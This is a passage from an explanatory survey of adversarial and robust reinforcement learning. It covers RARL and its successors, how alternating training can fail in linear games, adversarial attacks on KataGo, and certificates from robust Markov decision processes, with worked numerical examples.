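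Pinto and colleagues also froze the finished policies and trained a new adversary against each. The RARL policies kept higher returns than the baseline policies, although the paper shows these results only as curves. This test favours RARL because its policies had already been trained against similar adversaries. The new adversary was found by a search, and a stronger one might lower the return further. RARL policies also did better than the baseline in separate tests with changed mass and friction.

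RARL's training produces a policy and the last opponent it trained against. Running the policy against that opponent can give an example of disturbances that lower its return, which is useful for testing, but RARL provides no function $V$ to check and no lower bound on the return.

### Adversaries that change commands

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the policy's own commands instead of applying outside forces. A single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets its strength, in two versions of the problem:

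- In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's action with probability $\alpha$.
- In the noisy version, the machine always receives a mixture, $(1-\alpha)$ times the policy's action plus $\alpha$ times the adversary's.

Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, the policy chooses a push of 10 to the right, and the adversary chooses a push of 10 to the left. In the probabilistic version, the cart gets the policy's push nine times out of ten and the adversary's push one time in ten. In the noisy version, it gets a push of 8 to the right every time. The average push is the same in both versions, but Tessler and colleagues compare the first to sudden shoves and the second to a steady force or an incorrectly modeled mass.

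The probabilistic version is a special case of a robust Markov decision process. For problems small enough to store the value of every state in a table, Tessler and colleagues prove that an alternating algorithm converges to the value of the game, which is the highest return a policy can guarantee against every adversary of that strength. In each round, the algorithm finds the best policy against the current adversary, then improves the adversary by looking one step ahead. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the error halves in at most 69 rounds.

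For the noisy version, the best policy may have to choose its actions at random. The neural networks that Tessler and colleagues trained give one fixed action per state, so they may be unable to represent that policy. The convergence proof for the probabilistic version assumes exact calculations, so it does not apply to neural networks. Tessler and colleagues therefore describe their neural method as a heuristic.

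That method builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which a critic network estimates the return for each state and action, and the policy moves in the direction that raises the estimate. After tuning on Hopper, the researchers chose $\alpha=0.1$ for both versions. They made ten policy updates per adversary update in the probabilistic version and one in the noisy version. They then tested the policies on several MuJoCo tasks, replacing a growing share of the actions with random ones. Both versions beat ordinary DDPG on most tasks, even when nothing disturbed the policy.

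On InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary may have been too strong for the policy to learn to balance the pole. Random actions are also a milder test than the worst actions an adversary could choose. Neural training produces a policy trained against one learned adversary, with no proof of its return against others of the same strength.

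### Several adversaries, or a search over physical parameters

A policy trained against a single adversary may learn to counter only that adversary. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, therefore train several randomly initialized adversaries and pick one at random for each simulated run. The policy has to handle a wider range of attacks, and it gains less reward from a trick that works against only one adversary.

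Drawing adversaries at random also changes the objective to the policy's average return over the population, so good results against the other adversaries can offset a poor result against one. Domain randomization has the same weakness, but here each adversary is learning to lower the policy's return. The finished policy has faced a larger sample of attacks than a RARL policy, but not every possible attack.

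*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) presents M2TD3, which uses a stated range of physical parameters, such as cart masses from 1 to 11. Its adversary is a search over that range for the values at which the policy performs worst.

An ordinary critic estimates the return from a state and an action. The critic in M2TD3 also takes the physical parameters $\omega$, such as the cart's mass, as input, so it computes $Q(s,a,\omega)$. The policy does not receive $\omega$. Training follows the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action upwards to improve the policy, and the slope with respect to $\omega$ downwards to make the cart harder to control.

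Suppose the search is at a cart mass of 9 and the critic predicts a lower return for lighter carts. The search moves to a lighter cart, and the critic learns from simulated runs at that mass. A search that follows only the local slope can miss a mass with an even lower return at the other end of the range, so Tanabe and colleagues keep several candidate values at once.

M2TD3 produces a policy and a critic that can estimate the policy's return at any mass. The lowest of these estimates is not the lower bound $L$ that a certificate would prove, because the critic is a neural network fitted to simulated runs and nobody has bounded its error at masses between those runs. If the critic predicts 400 steps at a mass where the pole falls after 50, the search for the worst mass may never visit that one.

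### The price of a disturbance returns

RARL drew on H-infinity control but replaced its penalty on disturbance energy with a limit on the adversary's force. Two recent methods from Taeho Lee and Donghwan Lee again relate the cost to the disturbance energy.

Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, train a policy to control a four-rotor drone against an adversary that pushes it along three axes. The adversary chooses its push $w$ to raise the drone's cost minus $\eta^2\lVert w\rVert^2$. The neural algorithm borrows from TD3, a refinement of DDPG with two critics, and uses the more pessimistic of their estimates.

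Lee and Lee adjust the limit $\eta$ during training, raising it when the estimated total is positive and lowering it when the total is negative. If the total ends at or below zero, the drone's discounted cost is at most $\eta^2$ times the discounted disturbance energy, but this holds only for that particular adversary. A certificate would require the inequality to hold for every disturbance.

The March 2025 version of the work reports simulated tests on a model of the Crazyflie 2.0 drone. Random winds blew at up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 metres per second while the drone followed three paths, and each algorithm flew 500 test runs. The comparison methods were four common algorithms, DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO. Lower costs are better. On the first path, the robust method had an average cost of −9.20 in the lightest wind, against −7.63 for DDPG, the next best, and −5.04 in the strongest wind, against 0.18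 for DDPG and SAC.

The comparison is not entirely even, because Lee and Lee trained the other methods in random winds of at most 5 metres per second after those methods failed to learn reasonable policies in stronger winds. It is therefore unclear how much of the robust method's advantage comes from the adversary and how much from practice with stronger disturbances. DDPG stayed closer to the target than the robust method in the two lighter winds, by about 0.04 metres in the lightest. In the strongest wind, the robust method's average error was about 0.22 metres and DDPG's was about 0.36.

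The work also reports an "average H-infinity norm" for each algorithm, but this is a cost-to-disturbance ratio averaged over random winds rather than the largest ratio over all disturbances. On the first path, the robust method's figure falls from 247 in the lightest wind to 59 at 15 metres per second, then rises to 140 in the strongest wind, where DDPG does better, at 77. The cost includes a constant bonus for each step in the air, which can make it negative, so it is not an energy. Training produces a policy and a final value of $\eta$, but that value is not a proven gain.

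The newer method, CoDRA, removes $\eta$ altogether. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, make the policy lower, and the adversary raise, the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\lVert w_t\rVert^2\big]},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. They train on the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the division into a subtraction. The policy's updates then point in the same direction as in RARL and differ only in size. The adversary's updates change more, because it gains from a stronger disturbance only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the disturbance energy.

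If the adversary makes every push 10% stronger, for example, the disturbance energy rises by 21%, so the ratio of cost to disturbance energy increases only if the cost rises by more than 21%. In a linear system that starts at rest and has a quadratic cost, the cost rises by exactly 21%, so the adversary can raise the ratio only by changing the pattern of its pushes. A system that starts away from rest has some cost even without a disturbance, so an adversary could raise the ratio by hardly pushing. CoDRA weakens this incentive by adding 1 to the denominators in its updates.

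Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two simulated pole-and-cart tasks with 20 random starts per method. On the harder task, two poles form a chain and a fall ends the run with a penalty. During training, the adversary could push the upper pole with a force of up to 5. The tests instead applied a constant force:

| Constant force | CoDRA's cost | Best RARL or other comparison method | CoDRA's falls |
|---|---|---|---|
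| 0 | 0.08 | about 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 | 0% |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 | 8% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 | 78% |

At a force of 2, the best comparison method was DDPG trained with random pushes, which shows that random pushes alone help on this task but do not match CoDRA. At a force of 6, which exceeds the training limit, CoDRA's lead over RARL is small compared with the variation between random starts.

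CoDRA had no such advantage with a single pole. Without a disturbance, its cost was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL and 0.61 for ordinary DDPG. At a force of 6, its cost was 34.1 and RARL's was 28.5. Lee and Lee suggest that regulating the adversary helps most when an unregulated one would be most destabilizing. Both results fit this explanation, but two tasks are limited evidence.

Lee and Lee state that the ratio gives no formal H-infinity guarantee, because it measures one policy against one adversary. In the one-number system with $K=-6.6$, a long constant push gives a ratio of 0.62 without discounting, while a push that alternates in sign gives 1.88. If training had found only the constant push, the ratio would understate the worst case by a factor of three. CoDRA's training again produces a policy, along with estimates of its cost and of the disturbance energy under the final adversary.

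Neither of these two methods ran on hardware in the reported tests. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* describes an adversarial method that was tested on a real cart and pole and a real Furuta pendulum, which swings from a motor-driven rotating arm. Hardware tests show that a policy can cope with the friction, delays and other imperfections of those particular machines, which a simulator may leave out. The method derives formulas for the worst disturbance from the value function, so it doesn't need a trained adversary. The value function is an approximation fitted to data, so the formulas give the worst disturbance according to that approximation.

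## Does the trained adversary find the true worst case?

Each method in the previous section ends with a policy and an adversary or search meant to lower that policy's return. The return that the designer measures against this adversary or search is generally higher than the policy's worst-case return.

To see why, fix a policy $\pi$ and let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of all adversaries that the rules allow, for example every way of pushing the pole with a force of at most 5. Write $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the policy's return against adversary $\nu$. Training produces one member of the set, $\hat\nu$. The minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one member, so

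$$L\;\le\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;J(\pi,\hat\nu),$$

where $L$ is the lower bound that a certificate proves. Any adversary supplies a number on the right, and a better adversary supplies a lower one. A number on the left requires an argument that covers every adversary in $\mathcal{N}$. Suppose an operator needs a return of at least 300. If an adversary holds the policy to 250, the policy fails the requirement. If the best adversary anyone has trained holds it to 350, the question is still open.

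In the one-number system from the section on H-infinity control, we can calculate both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case return. Suppose the policy is $K=-6.6$, the system starts at $x_0=1$, and the return is minus the cost, with the adversary's energy penalty included. The return is −48.1 without a disturbance, −51.6 against the adversary $w=x$, −53.7 against $w=2x$, and −54.1 against $w=2.56x$, which is the worst case. The certificate $P=60$ guarantees a return of at least −60, and better certificates raise that guarantee to −54.1. With a neural network, the designer usually has only the upper bounds, which come from the adversaries that were tried.

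The final return doesn't show how well training went. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* points out that a high return may only mean the adversary was weak, and a low return may mean the policy was weak. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose their training settings by testing on separate tasks with altered mass and friction.

### Cycles and false equilibria

At a saddle point of the whole game, the trained adversary does find the worst case, because no other adversary in the set can lower the return further. Pinto and colleagues appeal to a theorem about such points when they introduce RARL:

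$$\max_\pi\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)=\min_\nu\max_\pi J(\pi,\nu).$$

On the left, the policy commits first and the adversary responds, and on the right the order is reversed. Committing first is never an advantage, so the left side is at most the right side in any game. The two sides are equal if the game has finitely many states and actions and both players can choose any policy, including random ones. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this finiteness condition explicitly.

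The theorem gives the value of an idealised game. RARL searches over the parameters of two neural networks, and the theorem does not imply that this search ends at that value. Pinto and colleagues explain that known exact methods take time exponential in the number of actions, so they train the two networks in turn. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) likewise proves convergence to an equilibrium only for an idealised version of its driving game. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, repeats the equality and then describes a "weak adversary dilemma", in which the attacker may stop improving and the policy overfits to that attacker.

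Alternating training can also go round in circles. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a robot that has to walk east while an adversary sends wind from the north or the south. Suppose the returns are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Policy | North wind | South wind | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Walk carefully | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The max-min policy is to walk carefully. If training starts with a north wind and each side finds its best reply in turn, the robot leans north and scores 100, the adversary switches to a south wind, the robot leans south and scores 100 again, and the cycle repeats. The robot never chooses to walk carefully, because against any single wind that scores 40 less than leaning into it. If training stops just after the robot's turn, the measured return is 100 but the worst-case return is 0.

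The equality fails here too, with 60 on the left and 100 on the right, because the adversary must choose a single wind. If it could choose the wind by coin toss before each run, leaning would earn 50 on average and careful walking 60, so both sides would equal 60. A single network that gives one push per state can't randomize this way. Adding independent noise at every step doesn't help much, since the noise cancels out over a run. This is one reason to train against a population of adversaries and draw one for each run.

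Even without cycles, gradient training can stop too early. It changes a network's parameters in small steps and stops when no small change helps. The adversary may stop at a local minimum of the return, where slightly different pushes do less damage but a completely different pattern would do far more. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the main difficulty, because the return is often highly non-convex in the adversary's parameters. Both training algorithms can therefore stop at a pair of networks that is not a saddle point.

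### Instability in a linear game

Zhang and colleagues found that RARL's alternating scheme also failed on linear systems, where the saddle point is known, so these problems don't come only from neural networks. They gave the algorithm exact gradients, which ruled out sampling noise as a cause.

Their example is the same one-number system, in which the policy is $u=-Kx$, the adversary is $w=-Lx$, and the saddle point is $K=-5.4957$, $L=0.8834$. With both players active, each step multiplies the state by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. From $x_0=1$, the cost minus the adversary's penalty is

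$$C(K,L)=\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)^2},$$

as long as the multiplier lies between −1 and 1.

The first run starts from $K=-4.6$, the stable policy without a certificate, and $L=0$. Zhang and colleagues hold $K$ fixed and improve $L$ by natural policy gradient, a rescaled form of gradient ascent, with a step size of only $10^{-10}$. The updates drive the system toward instability. The formula gives a net cost of 36.7 at $L=0$, 51.3 at $L=1$, 103 at $L=2$ and 513 at $L=2.4$. The cost grows without limit as $L$ approaches 2.47, where the multiplier reaches 1, so the adversary has no best reply. The run does expose a policy whose worst-case cost is infinite. But beyond $L=2.47$ the cost and its gradient are undefined, so $K$ is never updated, and an experiment on a physical machine would already have gone wrong.

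Starting from a better policy does not guarantee stability. The second run starts from $K=-6.6$, which has a certificate, and gives each side 100 updates per turn with a step size of 0.005. The adversary goes first and converges to its best reply, $L=-2.5606$. The policy then improves against this fixed adversary. Zhang and colleagues report that $K$ moves into the unstable region, and would do so at any step size if the turn lasted long enough.

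The cause is the penalty on disturbance energy. The frozen adversary always applies $w=2.56x$, whether or not that still makes sense, and incurs a penalty of $13.6x^2$ per step. The policy's own cost is $(1+K^2)x^2$, which falls below this penalty once $K$ rises above −3.55. From there on, a larger state lowers the net cost, which is the policy's cost minus the adversary's penalty. The net cost against this adversary falls from 54.1 at $K=-6.6$ to 9.1 at $K=-4.6$ and −53.7 at $K=-3$, and it has no lower limit as $K$ approaches −2.92, where the loop becomes unstable. $K$ passes the correct answer after about ten updates and reaches the unstable region after roughly 70. Long before that, at $K=-3.78$, the policy can no longer stabilize the system even without a disturbance.

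Throughout that turn, the policy's measured cost against its current adversary keeps improving, so a designer watching only that measure would see steady progress until failure.

### The double-loop method

Zhang and colleagues prove that a different schedule works. Their double-loop method lets the policy take one small step, then trains the adversary from scratch until it reaches its best reply to the new policy, and repeats. The policy never has time to exploit an outdated adversary. Beyond the standard assumptions under which the linear game has a solution, the theorem needs the following conditions:

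- The starting policy $K_0$ has a certificate.
- The policy's step size is at most $1/(2\lVert R_u+B^\top\tilde P B\rVert)$. Here $\tilde P=P+PC(R_w-C^\top PC)^{-1}C^\top P$, and $P$ is the matrix that gives the worst-case cost of $K_0$.
- The adversary starts each inner loop from a reply that keeps the system stable, such as $L=0$. Its step size is at most $1/(2\lVert R_w-C^\top PC\rVert)$, with $P$ now the cost matrix for the current pair.
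- The inner loop runs to convergence, and the gradients are exact.

Under these conditions, every policy in the sequence has a certificate, and the sequence converges to the saddle point. The guaranteed rate is slow, with an error proportional to $1/N$ after $N$ policy updates, although convergence can be faster near the solution.

For $K_0=-6.6$, the largest permitted step size is about 0.018. With that step, $K$ moves to −5.78, −5.66 and −5.59 in the first three updates, and the worst-case net cost falls from 54.1 to 35.0, 34.3 and 34.1, compared with 33.97 at the saddle point. These are true worst-case costs because the inner loop has found the best reply each time.

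The failure when training starts from $K=-4.6$ can also be fixed. Zhang and colleagues first lower the policy's H-infinity norm by gradient descent, ignoring the adversary, until the policy qualifies for a certificate. After that, even alternating single updates of the policy and the adversary converged in their simulation. They have no proof that this alternation converges, and they found other cases in which training with a finite number of adversary updates failed despite a certified start.

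Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, study a related problem with the same optimal policy and do not require each update to be exact. The method still ends near the optimum if each update contains a small error, from noisy data or from stopping the inner loop early. They also show that the number of inner updates needed does not grow as training goes on, and give a version that learns from recorded data without a model. The system must still be linear, and the starting policy must still meet the gain limit.

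These proofs do not apply to a neural network controlling a nonlinear robot. In the linear game, a certified policy has exactly one stabilizing best reply, a matrix, and gradient ascent reaches it. A neural adversary may stop at a local optimum, and the policy is then updated against an attack that is not the worst case. Unusually, every stationary pair in the linear game is a saddle point, even though the cost is neither convex in $K$ nor concave in $L$. Nobody has shown this for neural networks in general. The step-size limit depends on a matrix $P$ that a nonlinear system doesn't have. The first condition requires a certified starting policy, which would already give the designer of a nonlinear controller most of what they need.

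Zhang and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work, though they note that the disturbance can represent the error of a linear approximation, which helps where that error is small. One reviewer of their paper remarked that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice, and asked whether classical robust control would work just as well if the matrices are known. For a known linear system it does, since the Riccati equation gives the saddle point directly. The result is useful mainly for showing how easily plain alternation fails.

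Neural versions still have trouble with stability. Wu and colleagues report that an unrestrained adversary keeps making a simulated walker fall, and the policy learns little from these falls. They add a risk term to the adversary's objective so that it eases off when the walker is already low, tilted or slow. On one walking task, this gave higher returns and less variation over five random starts than an ordinary adversary. This may well be the better way to train, but the adversary no longer aims for the lowest return, so there is even less reason to treat the return against it as the worst case.

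### Herds of adversaries

If one adversary gets stuck, others may not get stuck in the same place. Dong and colleagues train a "herd" of ten and, in each round, update only the three that currently do the most damage, then train the policy against those three. This objective is closer to max-min than an average over the whole population, and Dong and colleagues also intend it to keep the policy from adapting too much to a single unlikely attack.

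Dong and colleagues support the idea with two theorems about a fixed set of adversaries. The first concerns a set in which every possible adversary has a neighbour whose return is within $\epsilon$ of its own for every policy. The lowest return over the set is then within $\epsilon$ of the true worst case, so subtracting $\epsilon$ would give a lower bound on the worst case, which is close to a certificate. However, the theorem bounds the size of such a set only from below, so it doesn't show that a small herd is enough. They also concede that building such a set is intractable, since even checking that two adversaries are far enough apart means comparing them against every policy.

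The second theorem applies to adversaries drawn at random. If each draw has probability $q$ of being close enough to the worst adversary, then $\ln\delta/\ln(1-q)$ draws will include at least one that is close enough with probability $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence, that is about 3,000 draws when $q$ is one in a thousand and 3 million when it is one in a million. The theorem assumes that $q$ shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$. In a space of $d$ parameters it would normally shrink like $\epsilon^d$, and the networks in question have many thousands of parameters. The practical algorithm uses ten learning adversaries instead, and neither theorem covers it.

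The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Dong and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained new adversaries against it from ten random starts. The table gives normalized returns, first without a disturbance and then against the worst new adversary.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.78 → 0.42 | 0.77 → 0.16 | 0.85 → 0.36 |
| One adversary (RARL) | 0.79 → 0.54 | 0.72 → 0.19 | 0.84 → 0.34 |
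| Population, averaged | 0.84 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.34 |
| Herd, worst three | 0.95 → 0.84 | 0.87 → 0.52 | 0.84 → 0.68 |

Policies trained against the herd did best on all three tasks, though results varied widely between runs on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On those two tasks, policies trained by RARL did about as badly against a new adversary as policies trained without an adversary. When Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, RARL matched the herd on Hopper, so the ranking depends partly on the algorithm.

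They also tried a variant on Hopper that updates all ten adversaries in every round. Against new adversaries it scored 0.63, compared with 0.84 for the standard version. More surprisingly, the finished policy did badly against the worst member of its own herd, one it had trained against. Training can therefore fall short of the max-min objective because the adversaries miss the worst attack or because the policy fails to withstand an attack they have already found.

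### Go programs and new attackers

The longest contest of this kind was in Go, which suits the method well because it is a two-player game with opposite rewards and the attacker can only make legal moves. The best Go programs play far better than any human, but researchers had already trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a trick that amateurs can learn to use and to avoid.

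*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, one of which alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, much as RARL does. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on.

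The final version still lost to attackers trained after it was frozen. Their win rates depended on how much KataGo searched, measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. The last adversary in the series, which had trained for longer than the others, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

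The final adversary beat the fifth, sixth and eighth versions of KataGo, which had looked robust because the three intermediate adversaries trained to beat them had done poorly. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those earlier adversaries had got stuck in local minima and that these three versions were no more robust than the last. The gap in the inequality therefore appeared in practice, and it was found only because someone trained a better attacker.

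Adversaries also beat the other defences. KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training, and the resulting network never lost to the original adversary. But a retrained adversary using the ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and another new adversary used an unrelated trick to win 91% at 512 visits. After the developers added examples of both, a further adversary using a ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, and it lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary using the ring attack.

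In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer suggested why new attacks keep being found. There are an enormous number of different ring positions. A single adversary tends to find one or two weaknesses, more or less by accident, and then exploit them without searching for others, so training against it fixes only those weaknesses.

These win rates are for networks from 2024 and earlier. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026, and the new networks are stronger. The switch alone is weak evidence that they are immune, since greater strength did not protect the earlier networks and Tseng's transformer was also vulnerable. It is less clear how far the Go results apply to robots, because wind and friction are not chosen to exploit a controller's weaknesses. However, a max-min objective is meant to ensure good behaviour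 under every disturbance in the set, including those that only a determined opponent would find.

### Trained adversaries as tests

Most neural policies have no certificate, so a strong adversary is the best test available for them. On HalfCheetah, the RARL policies in the study by Dong and colleagues scored 0.76 under random noise and 0.19 against a newly trained adversary, so a test with random noise would have missed most of the problem. An adversary also produces a specific failure that engineers can replay and study.

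A robustness test depends on the strength of its adversary. The adversary from training is a poor choice because the policy has already adapted to it. It makes sense to freeze the policy, train several new adversaries from different starting points, and report the lowest return together with the computation used to find it.

Adversarial training can also make attacks harder without making them impossible. The new adversary beat the nine-round KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

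*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) measures robustness by the number of training steps an attacker needs before it can exploit a policy. In two simple games, this number rose with the size of the population the policy had trained against. The measure is useful for comparing policies, but it is specific to one attack algorithm, and a better algorithm could exploit the same policy in fewer steps.

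## What does the theory of robust Markov decision processes guarantee?

A trained adversary gives only an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return. For problems with few enough states to list in a table, the theory of robust Markov decision processes gives the exact worst-case return under one assumption about the uncertainty set. It also gives a lower bound that anyone can check, whether or not that assumption holds.

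The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) trace the subject to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Most current work builds on two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by El Ghaoui and Nilim. El Ghaoui and Nilim start from the practical problem that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, of which engineers often have only rough estimates. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extended the theory to a larger class of uncertainty sets.

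### A machine that may fail

Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 for each step it works. At the end of each step it breaks permanently with probability $q$, and a broken machine yields no reward. The operator knows only that $q$ lies between 0.05 and 0.15. The two states are working and broken, and the discount factor is 0.9. For now the operator has no decisions to make, so the policy is fixed.

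If $q$ were known, the value $v$ of a working machine would satisfy $v=1+0.9(1-q)v$, so $v=1/(1-0.9(1-q))$. This is 5.263 for $q=0.10$ and 4.255 for $q=0.15$, the worst $q$ in the range.

In a larger problem the worst dynamics are harder to spot, because the damage a transition does depends on what can happen afterwards. The robust Bellman operator deals with this one step at a time. It takes a value table $V$, with one number for each state, and computes a new table:

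$$(T^\pi V)(s)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The new entry for $s$ is the reward for one step plus the discounted expected table value of the next state, under whichever dynamics in the uncertainty set make this total smallest. For the machine, the table holds 0 for the broken state and $v\ge 0$ for the working state, so the minimum is at $q=0.15$ and the new entry is $1+0.765v$.

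The operator is monotone, meaning that raising an entry of $V$ never lowers an entry of the new table. It is also a contraction, meaning that if two tables differ by at most $d$ in every state, their updates differ by at most $\gamma d$. This holds because averaging over next states cannot widen the gap and discounting shrinks it. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same table $V^\pi$ from any starting table, and $V^\pi$ is the only table that equals its own update. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, an assumption explained below, $V^\pi(s)$ is exactly the policy's worst-case return from state $s$.

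### A value table as a certificate

Now suppose someone claims that a working machine is worth at least 4.25, and a broken one at least 0. To check the claim, compute one update and see whether any entry of the table exceeds it:

$$V(s)\le (T^\pi V)(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The update for the working state is $1+0.765\times4.25=4.25125$, which is at least 4.25. For the broken state, the update and the table's value are both 0. The table therefore passes the test, and 4.25 is a proven lower bound. A value of 4.5 would fail, because its update is 4.4425, which is less than 4.5.

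The proof resembles the one for the dissipation inequality in H-infinity control, where a condition on single steps adds up to a bound on the whole run. If the table passes, then under any dynamics in the set, $V(s_t)$ is at most the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Applying the same inequality to $V(s_{t+1})$, then to $V(s_{t+2})$ and so on, gives

$$V(s_0)\le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big]+\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_n)].$$

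The last term vanishes as $n$ grows, which leaves the return. The argument still holds if the dynamics change from step to step, as long as they stay in the set.

Every policy has a table that passes, namely $V^\pi$, which equals its own update. Grand-Clément shows that, for a rectangular set, $V^\pi$ solves the convex optimization problem of making the entries as large as possible while the table still passes. As with the matrix certificates for linear systems, the search then finds a certificate whenever one exists.

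The claim of 4.5 is false, but a table can also fail the check when all its entries are true lower bounds. For example, a table with valid lower bounds of 4.2 for the working state and −10 for the broken state fails because the −10 lowers the update for the working state to 2.86.

A table that fails the check can be repaired by subtracting $c/(1-\gamma)$ from every entry, where $c$ is the largest amount by which any entry exceeds its update. For the claim of 4.5, $c$ is 0.0575, so the correction is 0.575. The corrected table has 3.925 for the working state and −0.575 for the broken one, and it passes. Because $c$ is a maximum over all states, it is easy to find in a table but generally not when a neural network supplies $V$.

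### Choosing a policy

Suppose the machine also has a fast mode. It earns 1.2 per step, but its failure probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.30. The operator's best estimate of the failure probability is 0.10 for both modes.

| Mode | Reward per step | Value if failure probability is 0.10 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.0 | 5.26 | 4.26 |
| Fast | 1.2 | 6.32 | 3.24 |

Ordinary planning with the best estimate leads to the fast mode, while the max-min objective leads to the slow one. If the estimate is right, the slow mode's return is about 17% lower than the fast mode's.

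To find the best policy, robust value iteration uses the operator $T$, which also maximizes over what the policy does in each state:

$$(TV)(s)=\max_\pi\,(T^\pi V)(s).$$

For a working machine, the update is the larger of $1+0.765v$ (slow) and $1.2+0.63v$ (fast). Starting from a table of zeros, the first four updates set the working state's entry to 1.20, 1.96, 2.50 and 2.91, and the tenth sets it to 3.99. The fast mode gives the larger value in the first two updates because, with only one or two steps left, its extra reward outweighs the risk. The slow mode gives the larger value in all later updates, and the sequence converges to 4.255.

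The contraction property also implies that updating can stop once an update changes no entry by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, because the table is then within $\epsilon$ of its limit. In this example, the general bound in Grand-Clément's notes guarantees an accuracy of 0.01 within 71 updates, though 26 are enough.

The certificate still holds here if the updates stop early. The rewards are never negative and the first table is all zeros, so no update lowers any value in the table. After ten updates, 3.99 is a proven lower bound for the policy that the next update selects.

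### Rectangularity and what it costs

The operator minimizes separately in each state, which gives the exact worst case if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in others. An uncertainty set with this property is called s-rectangular. If the adversary can also choose separately for each action in a state, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. The 2005 papers treat this case.

Real uncertainties are often linked across states. Suppose the machine alternates between two working states, A and B, and earns 1 per step in both. Each state has its own failure probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and the operator knows that the two add up to 0.2. When the machine starts in A, the worst case is 0.15 in A and 0.05 in B, and the value is

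$$\frac{1+0.9\times0.85}{1-0.81\times0.85\times0.95}=5.10.$$

The operator $T^\pi$ ignores the link between the two states. It uses 0.15 in both A and B, a combination that no machine in the set can have, and again gives 4.255. This is still a valid lower bound, because the larger set that $T^\pi$ in effect uses contains every machine in the original set. However, it is about 17% too low, so someone who needs a value of 5 would reject a machine that is good enough.

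The links can also be between actions. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, a policy chooses between two actions in a starting state. Each action leads to either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The first action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be any value from 0 to 1. Always taking the same action has a worst-case return of 0. Choosing by a fair coin toss each time gives an expected return of 2.37 for every $p$ when the discount factor is 0.9. If we ignore the link and treat the set as (s,a)-rectangular, the adversary can make both actions lead to the bad state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0.

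Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, write that s-rectangular sets are less conservative than (s,a)-rectangular sets and typically lead to better policies. However, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, as in the coin-toss example, whereas (s,a)-rectangular problems always have a deterministic best policy. Each update is also harder to compute. The paper's algorithms handle several common s-rectangular sets orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often take only a logarithmic factor longer than ordinary value iteration.

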